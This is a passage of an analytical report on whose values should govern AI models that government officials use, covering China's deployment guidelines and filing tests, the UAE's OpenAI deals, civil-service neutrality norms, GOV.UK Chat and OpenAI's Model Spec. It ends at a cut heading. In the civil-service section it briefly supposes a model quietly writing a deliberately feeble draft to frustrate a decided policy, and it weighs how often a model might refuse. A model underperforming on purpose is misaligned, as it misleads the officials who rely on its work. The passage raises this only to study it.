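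When officials use a foreign model in Chinese, its answers may also be closer to the Party's views than supporters expect. Waight and colleagues found Chinese state media throughout a public training dataset of the kind Western developers use. They searched partly for text resembling articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, the Party's study app, according to their page *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*

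Chinese academics also defend customization as a way to make models more accurate. In *从“通用”到“垂直”* ("From General to Vertical"), Zhang and Duan (2026), who work at a school of Marxism in Guangzhou, discuss models for ideological and political education. They define such a model as a general one trained further on closely related material so that it carries the right standpoint and values. They expect it to be more accurate, reliable and secure than a general model, which is trained on unselected web text. This is plausible for questions such as what a Party congress decided, but much less plausible for whether a policy worked, since selected official texts may leave out evidence that it didn't.

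### China's guidelines for government models

China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* come closest to putting this view into administrative practice. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, issued them with the state planning commission on 10 October 2025. They are a "basic reference" for departments rather than a law, and they list thirteen uses, from answering the public's questions and drafting documents to predicting market risks and assessing policies.

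The guidelines open by taking Xi Jinping Thought, the doctrine named after China's leader, as the guide for the whole effort. Chinese policy documents on almost any subject open this way. The political content comes from more practical rules. No later clause requires departments to train a model on the doctrine or test whether it can recite it.

For common tasks such as drafting, departments should use only models that the developer has filed with the internet regulator. Filing involves a safety assessment that includes political tests. By December 2023, CAICT had counted at least 56 companies with products in Chinese government, and only 15 of them had filed models, so the rule would exclude many suppliers unless they filed later. For specialized work such as law enforcement, departments may train a model on their own data.

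Provinces may run a model centrally and offer it to the levels below. Prefectures follow the province's requirements, and counties should in principle use the same model as the government above them instead of building their own. The stated reasons are to avoid waste, security risks and "model silos". But this also lets a choice of wording made in a provincial capital reach every township clerk in the province, and counties have little chance to choose differently.

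The guidelines require departments to keep records of where their training data comes from. The data should "objectively reflect" policies, procedures and the effectiveness of governance. When departments approve training data, they are also told to draw on the news media's skill in reviewing content. News organisations in China work under Party leadership, and their editors learn which phrases are politically safe. The news media clause is probably the most direct way for the party line to enter a government model, though editors can also catch factual errors.

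Once the model is running, departments set up a mechanism for deciding which questions it should answer and which it should refuse. They deal promptly with illegal, harmful or "sensitive" content, though "sensitive" is not defined. They also keep logs and audit them regularly. The guidelines treat this as a security measure and don't specify who reads the logs, but the logs may well deter an official from asking why a local scheme failed. An inspector could also use them to count the questions the model refused.

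The guidelines give the model a "supportive" role. It drafts and suggests, and the interface warns users about its limits. When departments serve the public, they should check the output, for example by having a person review it or by comparing several models.

The guidelines contain fewer ideological requirements than their opening suggests. These requirements cover the guiding doctrine, the handling of sensitive content and, in effect, the use of filed models and news editors. The guidelines cover accuracy more fully, with provisions on reliable and traceable data, checks against invented facts, tests before launch and feedback from users. The rules on secrecy have the firmest wording. Classified information must stay off the network, and departments must install guardrails that keep state secrets and "work secrets" out of unclassified models. An official could satisfy all the rules on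 accuracy and secrecy with a model that didn't follow a party line.

These demands can also conflict. A figure for a county's pension deficit may be accurate, sensitive and a work secret at once, and the guidelines have no rule for deciding which of the three matters most.

### The tests behind filing

Chinese regulators have sometimes written political requirements that companies could not follow. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes a rule on recommendation algorithms that required platforms to "actively transmit positive energy", which was too vague to enforce. In April 2023 the regulator drafted a later rule that would have required developers to guarantee that all training data and output were true and accurate. Scholars and companies objected that nobody could do this, and the final version was less strict.

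*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), or TC260-003, set out how developers should assess a model before filing. In it, TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, replaced much of the vagueness with counts and pass marks. The document's successor, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), or GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 and keeps the same counts and pass marks. Both apply to services for the public, but they also affect officials' tools because the guidelines direct departments to filed models.

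The standard lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of the "socialist core values", a Party list of twelve values that runs from prosperity to friendship. For these eight, the standard prohibits certain content in the output, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, harm to the national image, threats to unity and social stability, ethnic hatred, pornography, and false and harmful information. It does not test whether a model promotes the values. Nine other risks concern discrimination, and the rest cover matters such as trade secrets, privacy and unreliable answers.

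Developers must keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords and update it weekly. The list must include at least 200 keywords for each core-values risk and at least 100 for each kind of discrimination. These minimums add up to 2,500, so the developer decides how to distribute the other 7,500.

| What the assessor tests | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of answers | 2,000 questions | 1,000 | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
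| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions | 300 | At most 5% refused |
| Training data, by hand | None | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | None | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |

The third test's questions must cover China's political system, beliefs, image, history and heroic martyrs, among other subjects, and the model may refuse no more than 15 out of 300. A developer therefore can't pass by making the model refuse every question that mentions the Party. The model has to say something about the political system, and the safety test limits what it can say.

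The pass marks are loose compared with the long list of risks. A model can give 100 faulty answers to 1,000 test questions and still pass. Developers write their own question banks, and TC260 let them run the assessment themselves, provided at least three responsible people signed the report, or hire someone else to run it. So two developers with quite different ideas of what harms the national image could both pass.

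To improve accuracy, the standard requires developers to make answers conform more closely to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". The two agree on the boiling point of water, but on a disputed policy, mainstream perception may be whatever the newspapers print. A model could then become more accurate by this measure as it moved closer to the official account.

The 2024 document also barred developers from training on information that China's internet laws block, and required companies building on someone else's model to choose one filed with regulators. Neither clause appears among the successor's main requirements. The successor still bars developers from using a data source if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or "unhealthy". A foreign newspaper that often criticises the Chinese leadership would presumably exceed that limit.

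### Models trained on Xi Jinping Thought

In May 2024 an institute under China's Cyberspace Administration announced a language model based largely on Xi Jinping Thought, as Zhuang reported in *China rolls out large language model AI based on Xi Jinping Thought*. The system, which Western newspapers nicknamed "Chat Xi PT", was closed and still in internal testing. It is the best-known example of a model that a ruling party has trained on its own doctrine.

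Some of its training material was political. Engadget's *Sure, why not*, drawing on the Financial Times, lists more than a dozen books attributed to Xi, along with regulations, policy documents and state media reports. A single training document mentioned Xi over 86,000 times and urged citizens to stay aligned with the Party's leadership "in thought, politics, and action".

But the doctrine was one of seven databases, and the other six mostly concerned information technology, according to The Independent's *China's latest AI chatbot is trained on President Xi Jinping's political ideology*. Tom's Hardware noted that users could choose which database the model drew on, which suggests that the model retrieved text from the databases as well as being trained on them. Table.Media (2024), a German news service, thought the coverage had misunderstood the system. It described the model as an aid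 to digital administration, for tasks such as navigating databases, and said Xi's philosophy played only a secondary role.

Both accounts may be right. An official who selected the technical collection would have a fairly ordinary research assistant, while one who selected the other collection would have a guide to doctrine. Fortune (2024) called the intended use unclear. An arm of the Chinese state was willing to train a model on doctrine, but we can infer little from this about what most Chinese officials use.

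### How local governments' models answer

Local officials mostly use general models with local additions. In February 2025 Futian, a district of Shenzhen, introduced 70 "AI public servants" built on DeepSeek-R1, according to the Global Times' *Shenzhen Futian launches DeepSeek-based AI employees* (2025). The district trained them further for particular departments and connected them to 120 million pieces of government data. The systems handled 240 kinds of task, and the district reported that they corrected document formats with over 95% accuracy.

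Those figures cover formats, speed and the routing of requests, but not what the system writes when an official asks whether a campaign from Beijing has failed. Futian also acted eight months before the national guidelines, which would probably steer such a district towards a model shared with the levels above it. Suppliers have adjusted their sales material to the guidelines. Alibaba Cloud's *数字政府2.0* (2026) ("Digital Government 2.0"), for example, repeats the guidelines' four groups of uses almost item by item.

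The best evidence about political answers comes from models that anyone can use. In *Guided Intelligence*, Colville, Yang and colleagues tested models from ten companies, some Chinese and some that had built on Chinese models. They looked for "information guidance", the Party's practice of steering opinion by choosing what to promote as well as what to suppress. None of the ten was completely free of it. Developers struggled to remove it, and versions of DeepSeek that outsiders had "uncensored" answered more questions but still gave guided answers.

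This fits the filing tests fairly well, since models lose marks on those tests for not answering questions about China's political system. It also suggests that a district that tunes such a model on its own files will inherit most of the guidance without writing it. Still, the study was qualitative, Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency paid for it, and it did not cover any government's internal system. A US government evaluation of DeepSeek also tested the model rather than an official deployment. A county's model could be stricter than the public one, or franker because outsiders can't see it.

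### The United Arab Emirates

In the monarchies, the ruling family's line is probably a few expectations about religion, foreign policy and respect for the rulers, which officials learn on the job. The monarchies have no doctrine as long or as closely edited as Xi Jinping Thought, so anyone who wanted a model to follow the family's line would first have to write much of it down.

In February 2026 the news site Semafor reported that OpenAI was fine-tuning a version of ChatGPT for the UAE's government. The report relies partly on unnamed sources, so it is weak evidence of what the rulers want in such a model's answers. Fine-tuning also has innocent uses, such as teaching a model the local dialect or the style of official letters, and OpenAI has published rules that limit how much a localized version may differ from the standard one.

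OpenAI's public agreements since then concern administration. In November it signed four with Abu Dhabi, the largest of the seven emirates, covering government services, energy, investment and education, according to the Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* (2026). A first pilot checks food import applications, and officials make the final decision. The system compares routine cases with government rules and links each result to the exact clause, according to CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi & OpenAI Launch Machine-Readable Government Initiative* (2026). Essaid's *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* (2026) quotes a senior Abu Dhabi official as saying the partnership began early in the year. That timing fits Semafor's story but doesn't establish that the import checker and the fine-tuned ChatGPT are the same project.

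Linking a decision to a clause in the law is a much more open way to follow a ruler's wishes than tuning a model. The ruling house changes the law, the system applies it, and an importer whose label is rejected can look up the rule. This works for food labels but would be little help with a speech on foreign policy, where the official position is mostly a matter of tone.

The UAE's federal government has a larger programme. On 27 November it named the first 17 partners in FedAI, a shared platform through which ministries can get models and tools, as Gokulan (2026) reported in *UAE's next AI leap*. The government plans to train 80,000 federal employees and to hand half of its sectors, services and processes to AI agents within two years. At least 90% of the agent systems are to run inside secure government infrastructure. None of the targets Gokulan lists concerns political content. If the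 rulers add political instructions, running the systems internally will make those instructions harder for outsiders to find.

Colville and colleagues refer to cases in India, Malaysia and the UAE in which local developers adapted Chinese models to censor material on human rights or to promote narrower definitions of those rights. These cases make it fair to ask whether the UAE has asked OpenAI for similar changes, though they do not show that it has.

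### What happens to bad news

A ruling party needs to know when its policies are failing, and officials who hear only the party line may be unable to tell the party so. In 1958, Chinese local officials reported enormous grain harvests because the leadership expected them. The state took grain based on those reports, and tens of millions of people died in the famine that followed.

A model could make the same failure happen faster and be harder to notice. Suppose a county's self-employed workers stop paying into the pension fund after the retirement age rises, and an official asks the model for a progress report. The model draws on the documents that editors approved, which describe the policy's goals and achievements, and writes a fluent page about steady progress. The province's model then summarises a hundred such pages for the capital. Nobody has lied, but the summary doesn't mention the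 missing contributions. If these reports later enter the shared datasets, the next version of the model will be trained on them.

Supporters reply that the party line governs the state's aims and public statements, and that the leadership has always wanted the facts in private. "Seek truth from facts" is itself a Party slogan, and Chinese state news agencies have long written confidential reports for leaders about scandals and unrest that their public pages leave out. The guidelines can support this reply, because a model that hid failures would be useless for the policy assessment they describe. They have models analyse public feedback, market reactions, economic indicators and social satisfaction to find how far a policy has met its goals and what problems it may have.

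The reply works well for problems that officials can blame on execution. A report that 30,000 workers in one county have stopped contributing threatens the county's leaders but may please leaders in Beijing, who can send an inspector. The reply works much less well when the policy itself is the cause. A model can safely report that the contribution rules are too complicated, but a finding that the leadership should not have raised the retirement age may count as sensitive content even if it is true. An assessment model could then report every problem correctly and consistently fail to identify the policy that caused it.

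The software also has to keep private facts separate from the public line. The guidelines do not describe a franker mode for internal use, and they send ordinary drafting to filed models that developers tuned for the public. A leadership that meant the reply seriously could give its assessors a separate model with unfiltered data and protect the officials who use it from punishment for what they ask. The simplest test would be to give this model the records of a policy that the Party has admitted was a failure, with the admission removed, and see whether it finds the problem.

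### The pension briefing on this view

China began to raise its retirement ages in January 2025, so an official there could easily need the two-page briefing. A model that follows this view opens by quoting the leadership's decision. It explains that people are living longer and the workforce is shrinking, and it presents the reform as part of the Party's plan for national development. It relies on the finance ministry's forecast because that is the authoritative source. It includes the university study only if the study supports the forecast or the reader is senior enough to need it.

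The draft includes no opposition case, because there is no lawful opposition. It still covers the builders and nurses, under a heading such as "public concerns", where it notes that they may find it hard to work longer and recommends flexible retirement and patient explanation. It might mention that people in poorer provinces die younger as a reason to spend more on health there, but not as an argument against the reform.

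A good version for internal readers adds what the leadership needs to hear: how many workers have stopped contributing, which cities have had complaints, and where the fund will run short first. A bad version replaces this with a paragraph on how warmly the policy has been received. A filed model could write either version, and the filing tests would not detect the difference.

In the Emirates, the same request would produce a draft that begins with the rulers' vision for the country. It would probably leave out the builders, since most are foreigners and the state pension is for citizens.

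If the Chinese leadership later abandoned the reform, the official could enter the same request again and get a draft in favor of the lower retirement age, with the change described as a natural development of the same doctrine. The new draft would probably not mention that the model had recently produced arguments for the opposite position.

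## The view that civil-service professional norms should govern

Many democracies already have rules for career officials, who must work for whichever party wins. Supporters of this view would apply the same rules to a ministry's model. It would still take its policies from ministers, but they couldn't instruct it to leave out inconvenient evidence, write campaign material or work less well for their successors.

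This view is appealing partly because nobody has to invent a new set of values. Officials already know the civil service's professional norms and have argued about the hard cases for over a century.

### From patronage to neutral competence

In early Victorian Britain, ministers often gave government posts to relatives and supporters. Sir Stafford Northcote and Sir Charles Trevelyan attacked the practice in a report they finished in November 1853. They wrote that government work attracted "the unambitious, and the indolent or incapable" (quoted in Duggett, 1997, *The Evolution of the United Kingdom Civil Service 1848-1997*). They proposed a central examination and promotion on merit, and wanted permanent officers subordinate to ministers but independent and able enough to advise them and "to some extent to influence" them. Governments adopted the plan slowly. A Civil Service Commission began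 work in 1855, and competitive examinations followed in 1870. From 1884, officials who stood for election had to resign.

When ministers can't choose staff for their loyalty, their successors can trust the same staff. If each minister could tune the ministry's model for loyalty, something like patronage would return, with a loyal model in place of loyal appointees.

In his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, the German sociologist Max Weber treated this self-restraint as a matter of honour. Officials should administer "without scorn and bias" and leave the fighting to politicians. As Armstrong later would, he expected officials to carry out even an order they had objected to as if they agreed with it. Weber thought the whole apparatus would collapse without this discipline. He held that a political leader's honour lies in taking a personal responsibility that can't be passed to anyone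 else. By that standard, a minister could never defend a decision by saying that the model recommended it.

The American political scientist Herbert Kaufman (1956), in *Emerging Conflicts in the Doctrines of Public Administration*, gave this ideal its usual name, neutral competence. He meant the ability to do the work of government expertly and by "explicit, objective standards" instead of personal or party loyalties. He argued that Americans had organised their government to pursue representativeness, then neutral competence, then executive leadership. Overeem (2010), in *The politics-administration dichotomy*, points out that the term combines expertise with the absence of political involvement. A model can have one without the other. It could stay out of politics by declining every question about pensions, which would make it useless, or it could write excellent briefings for only one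 party.

Kaufman noted that supporters usually presented neutral competence as a way to fulfil democracy, because they expected well-run offices to give elected politicians more control over policy. The same argument is the best reply to people who would let ministers choose all of a model's values, since a minister with reliable figures can steer a reform better than one who gets only agreement from staff and software.

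### The Code's values as tests

Britain's version of these norms is *The Civil Service code* (UK Government, 2015), which forms part of each official's contract. It has four core values:

- integrity, which means putting the obligations of public service above one's own interests
- honesty, which means being truthful and open
- objectivity, which means basing advice and decisions on rigorous analysis of the evidence
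- impartiality, which means acting only on the merits of the case and serving governments of different parties equally well

According to the Institute for Government, only an act of Parliament can change the core requirements. Ministers can add others by laying them before Parliament, which doesn't have to vote on them.

The Code covers people, so a ministry would have to adapt it before applying it to a model. The first two columns below come from the Code, and the other two show one possible adaptation.

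| Value | Duty of the official | Behaviour of the model | A way to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Don't use the position to further private interests | Gives its own developer no advantage | Ask it to compare bids from its developer and a rival, then swap the names |
| Honesty | State facts truthfully, correct errors and never knowingly mislead ministers or Parliament | Points out a wrong figure, even one the official supplied | Plant an outdated figure in the notes for a parliamentary answer |
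| Objectivity before a decision | Present the options and facts accurately, including inconvenient ones | Includes evidence against the minister's preferred option | Hide one such study among twenty documents and see whether it reaches the briefing |
| Objectivity after a decision | Don't frustrate the policy | Works equally well on policies it advised against | Have experts grade its plans for both kinds of policy without knowing which is which |
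| Impartiality | Don't unjustifiably favour particular people or interests | Treats like cases alike | Change only the applicant's name or home town in a request for a letter |
| Political impartiality | Serve any government equally well and do no party work | Helps ministers of every party to the same standard and declines to write campaign material | Send the same request on behalf of two opposed parties, then ask for a leaflet |

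The planted figure is the easiest check to score, because the model either flags it or doesn't. The last check is much harder to score, because the judges must first agree on what "the same standard" means for two different policies.

The Code also bars officials from letting their own political views determine their advice. The nearest equivalent in a model is any political leaning it picked up in training. A conscientious official can notice a bias and correct for it, but a model may be unable to describe its leaning when asked. A ministry therefore needs to test the model for bias and can't rely on its answers about itself.

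Officials who think an order breaches the Code can go to their managers, then to a nominated officer and finally to the Civil Service Commission. If that fails and they still can't carry out the order, they have to resign. A model can't resign. The closest it can come is to refuse openly and give a reason, so that the official can write the document without it or raise the concern. It would have to refuse rarely, because the Code forbids officials to frustrate a policy by declining to act once it has been decided. A deliberately feeble draft would be worse than a refusal, since it would frustrate the policy without anyone noticing.

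### Candid in private, loyal in public

The Code's duties sometimes conflict. Suppose an official advises a minister that the pension reform's exemption for heavy work is too narrow and will leave out many builders. The minister goes ahead anyway, and the official later drafts a speech that presents the exemption as fair.

An official can do both within limits. They may leave their doubts out of the speech, but they must not mislead Parliament or anyone else, so they can't write that no builder will lose. If an opposition member asks how many will miss the exemption, the minister needs the true number. People use judgement to decide when leaving something out becomes misleading. A model would need an instruction such as "argue for the decision, but never state or imply anything that the evidence contradicts", and it would still sometimes get this wrong.

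Officials use discretion to keep private advice out of public statements, but software can easily mix the two. If a ministry stores candid advice in its retrieval collection, a tool for drafting public letters may quote it. The Code forbids disclosure without authority, and officials who expect their doubts to appear in public letters will also stop writing them down.

A change of government raises the same problem. By convention in Britain, new ministers don't see the advice officials gave to a previous government of another party. A model that searched all of a ministry's files would break this convention unless someone had restricted access to the old advice.

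The same model must therefore behave differently in three roles. When it advises, it should present inconvenient facts and alternatives, and indicate where the evidence is weak. When it drafts for a minister, it should treat the decision as made and argue for it with true statements. When it informs citizens, it should explain the rules and how to use them in the same way whether or not they voted for the government.

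Behaviour that suits one role goes wrong in another. A minister who asks for advice learns nothing from hearing the government's public position, and a woman who asks when she can retire doesn't need the case for the reform. The simplest solution is probably to give each role its own system prompt and document collection, and to show the official on screen which role is active.

Weber might have objected to the drafting role. He thought advocacy belonged to politicians and lawyers, and that officials often made a good cause look weak by arguing for it badly. British ministers partly solve this by appointing special advisers, political staff whom the Code exempts from its requirements of objectivity and impartiality. A ministry could give these advisers a more combative version of the model, but their code of conduct bars them from using official resources for party political activity.

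### The French duty of neutrality

French law requires public officials to be neutral in their duties and to respect secularism, which includes not showing their religious opinions at work. This duty mainly protects citizens, whom the state should treat the same whatever they believe. The British rules also protect citizens, but put more weight on whether the next minister can trust the same staff. A model that handled every pension claim fairly but wrote better briefings for one party could meet the French standard and fail the British one. French governments can replace many of the most senior officials. Weber used France's prefects, who represent the state in each region, as an example of "political" officials whom a government can move at any time.

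Other countries combine these ideas. German law requires federal officials to serve the whole people rather than a party, and Australia's Public Service Act describes the country's public service as apolitical.

France also has its own assistant for officials, which the state tested with 10,000 licences between December 2025 and June 2026 (DITP, *Expérimentation de l'Assistant IA dans la fonction publique*, 2026). The government's digital directorate, DINUM, had arranged to test models from the French company Mistral in the state's digital tools over the same period (DINUM, 2025). DINUM's *L'Assistant IA* lists the attractions as security, sovereignty and a service that ministries can share. These concern where the data goes and who pays, and have little bearing on how the assistant treats a disputed reform.

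The rules for users are more detailed. Under the five principles in DINUM's *Guide d'usage de l'IA pour les agents publics de l'État* (2026), officials remain responsible for their work, choose tools that suit their data, disclose their use of AI, use it ethically and sparingly, and keep learning about it. Political neutrality is not one of the five. The guide's passage on bias covers gender stereotypes, cultural prejudice and assumptions about income or education. It also mentions the overrepresentation of "certain points of view", which could include political ones, but its worked example is a job advertisement that assumes an assistant will be a woman.

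Some of the guide's advice would still help with political slant. Officials should ask the same question in several ways and look for inconsistencies, which is a simple way to find a slant. They should also label any note whose content the model produced, even if they edited it afterwards, so a minister would know to ask where the evidence came from. The uses the guide suggests include preparing answers to parliamentary questions from existing notes, where a slant could matter a great deal.

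In its *Chartes d'usage de l'intelligence artificielle*, INSP, the school that trains France's senior officials, places AI use within a professional ethic of neutrality, equal treatment, probity and exemplary conduct, which it expects staff, teachers and students to embody. The French interior ministry's charter, *Charte des usages éthiques de l'IA au MI* (Ministère de l'Intérieur, 2026), instead emphasizes vigilance, responsibility and transparency. It applies to officials and to contractors who design or supply the ministry's systems, so a neutrality rule there could also cover the people who write a system prompt.

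Countries other than France also commonly put the duty on the official. The Bennett Institute for Public Policy's *Balancing innovation and accountability* (2025) introduces a guide for British officials, in which models "inform, not determine, decisions" and officials use their own judgement to keep the work in line with civil-service values. This should work when a draft contains a wrong figure or a partisan phrase that an experienced official would notice, but it works badly when the draft leaves something out, such as a university study.

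### GOV.UK Chat

The British government built two assistants, Redbox for its officials and GOV.UK Chat for the public. GOV.UK Chat only informs citizens, the third of the three roles, and its design shows how much easier that role is.

The Government Digital Service (GDS) describes the system in its official record, *GOV.UK Chat*. The software first rejects any question that contains personal details such as a card number. The model then classifies the request. For a genuine question, a search program looks through about 100,000 of the government website's 700,000 pages, and the model writes an answer from the passages found, with links to the pages. A second call to a model checks the answer before the user sees it. GDS uses one of Anthropic's Claude models and hasn't trained it further. The system instructs the model to ignore what it learned in training, but it can't do so fully, because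 its command of English also comes from training.

The final check screens answers for several things, including "political rhetoric", according to GDS's *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* (2026). According to GDS's *Output guardrails* (2024), the team decided to add such a check in July 2024, after testers exposed problems that the team didn't think better prompts could fix. ITPro's *UK government trials chatbots in bid to bolster small business support* described improvements meant to stop the chatbot from taking a political position. The check's settings are in a private repository, so the public can't see where GDS draws the line between rhetoric and explanation.

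GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that more than 10,000 people asked 26,000 questions in two pilots, and that accuracy rose from an early 76% to 90%. Assessors rated an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards of published content. GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists six criteria for judging new versions: sticking to the retrieved pages, relevance, factual accuracy, completeness, reliability and "reputational safety". Political balance is not one of them, although a partisan answer would presumably count as a reputational risk.

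These choices probably keep out most party slogans, but they let in the government's framing, because departments write official guidance to explain policies that ministers have chosen. In 2013, for example, Britain cut housing benefit for social tenants with spare bedrooms. Ministers called this the removal of the "spare room subsidy", and opponents called it the "bedroom tax". A chatbot that worked only from official documents would tend to use the ministers' term, and would pass a test of whether it stuck to its sources. A filter for political rhetoric might well block "bedroom tax" but not "spare room subsidy".

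Official pages also leave things out. Pages on the pension age explain when people can claim but rarely discuss whether a later age is harder on manual workers. An answer that repeats this omission can still be rated fully accurate. When a new government rewrites the pages, its framing reaches the chatbot without anyone editing a prompt, because the search index updates each time a department publishes.

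This restriction is a reasonable trade-off for a public information service. Most people who ask about their pension want to know the current rule, and the links let them see who set it. The same restriction would make a model unsuitable for advising ministers, because government guidance is unlikely to contain the best case against government policy. Such a model's source collection also needs audit reports, academic studies and the opposition's costings.

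### Whether neutral officials have interests of their own

Critics of this view suspect that "professional norms" are really the preferences of officials. Dominic Raab, Britain's former deputy prime minister, accused a small minority of "very activist civil servants" of blocking reforms they disliked, as PoliticsHome (2023) reported. He was not a neutral witness, since he resigned in April 2023 after an independent report found that he had sometimes been intimidating and aggressive towards officials.

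Better evidence comes from people who admired the civil service. Weber observed that senior officials knew far more than their ministers about technical matters and had more power in routine business. In 1950, Sir Edward Bridges, a former Cabinet Secretary, told a Cambridge audience that every department builds up a "practical philosophy" from its experience. He thought officials had a duty to expose their ministers' ideas to it, though a reforming minister might have called that obstruction. Duggett quotes the passage as the most perfect statement of the administrators' ethos.

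The norms also have a political history. According to the historian Heather Ellis, Trevelyan recalled that the European revolutions of 1848 "gave us a shake" and made the government want to reform itself. In the United States, Kaufman found that many leaders of the movement for a professional civil service came from old elite families, and that some supporters had lost faith in the people's ability to rule themselves. This history weakens any claim that the norms are above politics, though it doesn't make them wrong.

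Overeem recounts a more theoretical objection from the American scholar Luther Gulick, who argued in 1933 that any official with discretion is compelled to make policy. A model uses discretion in every briefing when it decides which of five studies to put first. In 1949, Paul Appleby agreed that all administration is political but thought that only a small part of it is partisan. His position gives this view a more defensible form, in which a ministry's model can't avoid influencing policy but can stay out of party politics and show how it chose its evidence.

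A bias towards the status quo could enter a model without any official wanting it. A ministry's files contain risk assessments for proposed changes, and far fewer for leaving things as they are. A model that learns or retrieves from these files may treat every change as dangerous and the present system as normal. This bias would frustrate reformers of the left and the right equally, so comparing how the model treats each party wouldn't reveal it.

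Testers could check for a bias toward existing policy by reversing the starting point. They could first ask for a briefing on raising the pension age from 65 to 67, then ask for another based on documents from an imaginary country where the age is already 67 and a minister wants to lower it to 65. If the model describes the change as too risky both times, it may be biased toward whatever policy is in place. Some caution is reasonable because any change disrupts people's plans, so someone would still have to judge how much is too much.

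The objection is strongest if the civil service alone interprets its norms for the model. Ministers could add outside studies to the collection and require every briefing to estimate the cost of doing nothing. Officials would lose some of their influence over routine decisions, and following the Code should not stop the model from helping with that.

### The pension briefing under the Code

Suppose the government favours a higher pension age but the minister has not made the final decision. The model opens its two-page briefing with the choice and the cost of leaving the age where it is. It compares the finance ministry's forecast with the university study and explains which assumption accounts for most of the difference. It gives higher contributions and smaller payments as much space as the minister's favoured option. It includes an estimate of how many builders and nurses could not work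 for longer, and the gap in life expectancy between rich and poor. It mentions the opposition only because opposition votes affect whether a bill would pass. The draft ends with a recommendation, which the official can accept or change before signing.

The minister then decides to raise the age. The official switches the model to its drafting role and asks for an answer to a parliamentary question. The answer defends the decision, explains the exemption for heavy work and doesn't mention that the briefing recommended higher contributions. It also doesn't claim that nobody will lose, because the ministry's figures show that some will.

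Some months later, a roofer asks the public chatbot when he can draw his pension. It gives him the age, the form for claiming the exemption and a link to the official page. When he asks whether the change is fair, the chatbot replies that it can only explain the rules. If the opposition wins the next election and cancels the reform, the chatbot will give him a different answer about when he can draw his pension, but it will still only explain the rules if he asks about fairness.

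## The view that the developer's values and limits should stay in place

A ministry that wants its model to follow the minister's priorities or the civil service's norms usually has to start with a model that a company has already trained to behave in certain ways. Some people think the ministry should leave most of that behaviour alone. Several developers hold that certain rules must bind every customer, because states carry out most persecution and mass surveillance, and a rule against them that exempted governments would forbid very little. Some governments also prefer to add almost nothing to a commercial model, because they trust their officials to judge what it writes. A department that gives a model no political instructions can't be accused of hiding any, and whoever runs the department next won't have to remove them.

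Developers mainly defend their red lines, the uses or behaviours they forbid whatever the customer asks. A government that adds nothing of its own also keeps the developer's defaults, which are how the model behaves unless told otherwise. These defaults affect every paragraph of a pension briefing, which red lines rarely affect.

### What OpenAI promises, and to whom

The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rulebook for how its models should behave, ranks instructions by authority (OpenAI, 2025). Nobody can override the "root" rules, and only OpenAI can set the "system" rules below them. The instructions of the developer, which here means the customer who builds a tool on the model, rank third, and the user's rank fourth. Guidelines on matters such as style rank last, and a hint from the user is enough to change them. When a ministry builds its own assistant on an OpenAI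 model, the ministry is the developer and the official is the user, so the ministry's instructions take priority over the official's if they conflict.

Governments have asked OpenAI for versions of its AI adapted to their countries. OpenAI was already testing one for students in Estonia, with local curricula, when it published its localization policy, *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere*, in February 2026. The policy contains two sets of commitments. The first covers every deployment, including those under OpenAI for Countries, the company's programme of partnerships with states. The second applies only to products OpenAI provides directly to consumers. In its Model Spec, OpenAI encourages other customers to follow similar principles but does not require it.

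| Commitment | ChatGPT as OpenAI offers it to the public | A tool that a ministry builds on the model |
|---|---|---|
| No help with persecution, mass surveillance or weapons of mass destruction | Binding | Binding |
| No targeted or large-scale manipulation, and no eroding of civic participation | Binding | Binding |
| Privacy in conversations with the model | Binding | Binding |
| A local version keeps the substance and balance of the facts | Promised | Encouraged |
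| Answers indicate what the law has removed, and anything added | Promised | Encouraged |

A ministry could therefore tell its assistant to present the higher pension age as necessary and to play down the opposition's objections. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* classes objectivity as a default that explicit instructions can override, and argues that requiring an explicit instruction keeps the change "transparent and legible". The change is legible to whoever writes the system prompt, but an official who can't see that prompt might ask for a balanced draft and not get one.

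One could argue that such a prompt breaks the red line on manipulation, particularly if it reaches 50,000 officials. OpenAI would decide, and its rulebook forbids large-scale manipulation but also lets customers choose a point of view. OpenAI would probably allow an instruction to argue for a lawful policy and reject one to frighten particular groups of pensioners out of voting.

OpenAI gives customers this freedom partly because, it writes in the Spec, those who impose overly restrictive rules on their users "will be less competitive in an open market". That may be true of a shop's chatbot, but a ministry of social affairs has no competitor that officials can move to if its assistant is unfair to the opposition.

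Some deployments are hard to classify as either consumer products or tools for organisations. A national ChatGPT that OpenAI runs for a country's citizens looks like a consumer product, so the fuller commitments should apply. A version for officials, such as the one OpenAI was reportedly tuning for the United Arab Emirates, looks more like a tool for an organisation. The red lines would still apply to it, but the policy contains no clear promise that it would keep the same balance of facts as the public version.

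### The October 2026 edition

OpenAI replaced that Spec on 29 October 2026 with one organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The commitments that matter to a ministry barely changed. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two editions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the red lines unchanged and the order of authority fundamentally the same. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most rules remain defaults that customers and users can change, and that the model may take a side when asked but should otherwise treat questions objectively.

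The new edition gives more guidance on what a model should do when it has reason to think an instruction is unwise. The model may point out consequences the person has overlooked, but it must not treat its guess about what they would eventually want as a decision they have made. The same applies to instructions from the customer. In a ministry, this would come close to Armstrong's rule that officials should warn the minister and then carry out the decision.

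Mowshowitz also noticed that OpenAI now gives more prominence at the root level to preventing violations of "applicable laws". Most customers have no control over those laws, but a government with a majority can change them. A request the model should have refused last year may then become acceptable, provided it doesn't cross one of the red lines.

### Anthropic's constitution and its terms for governments

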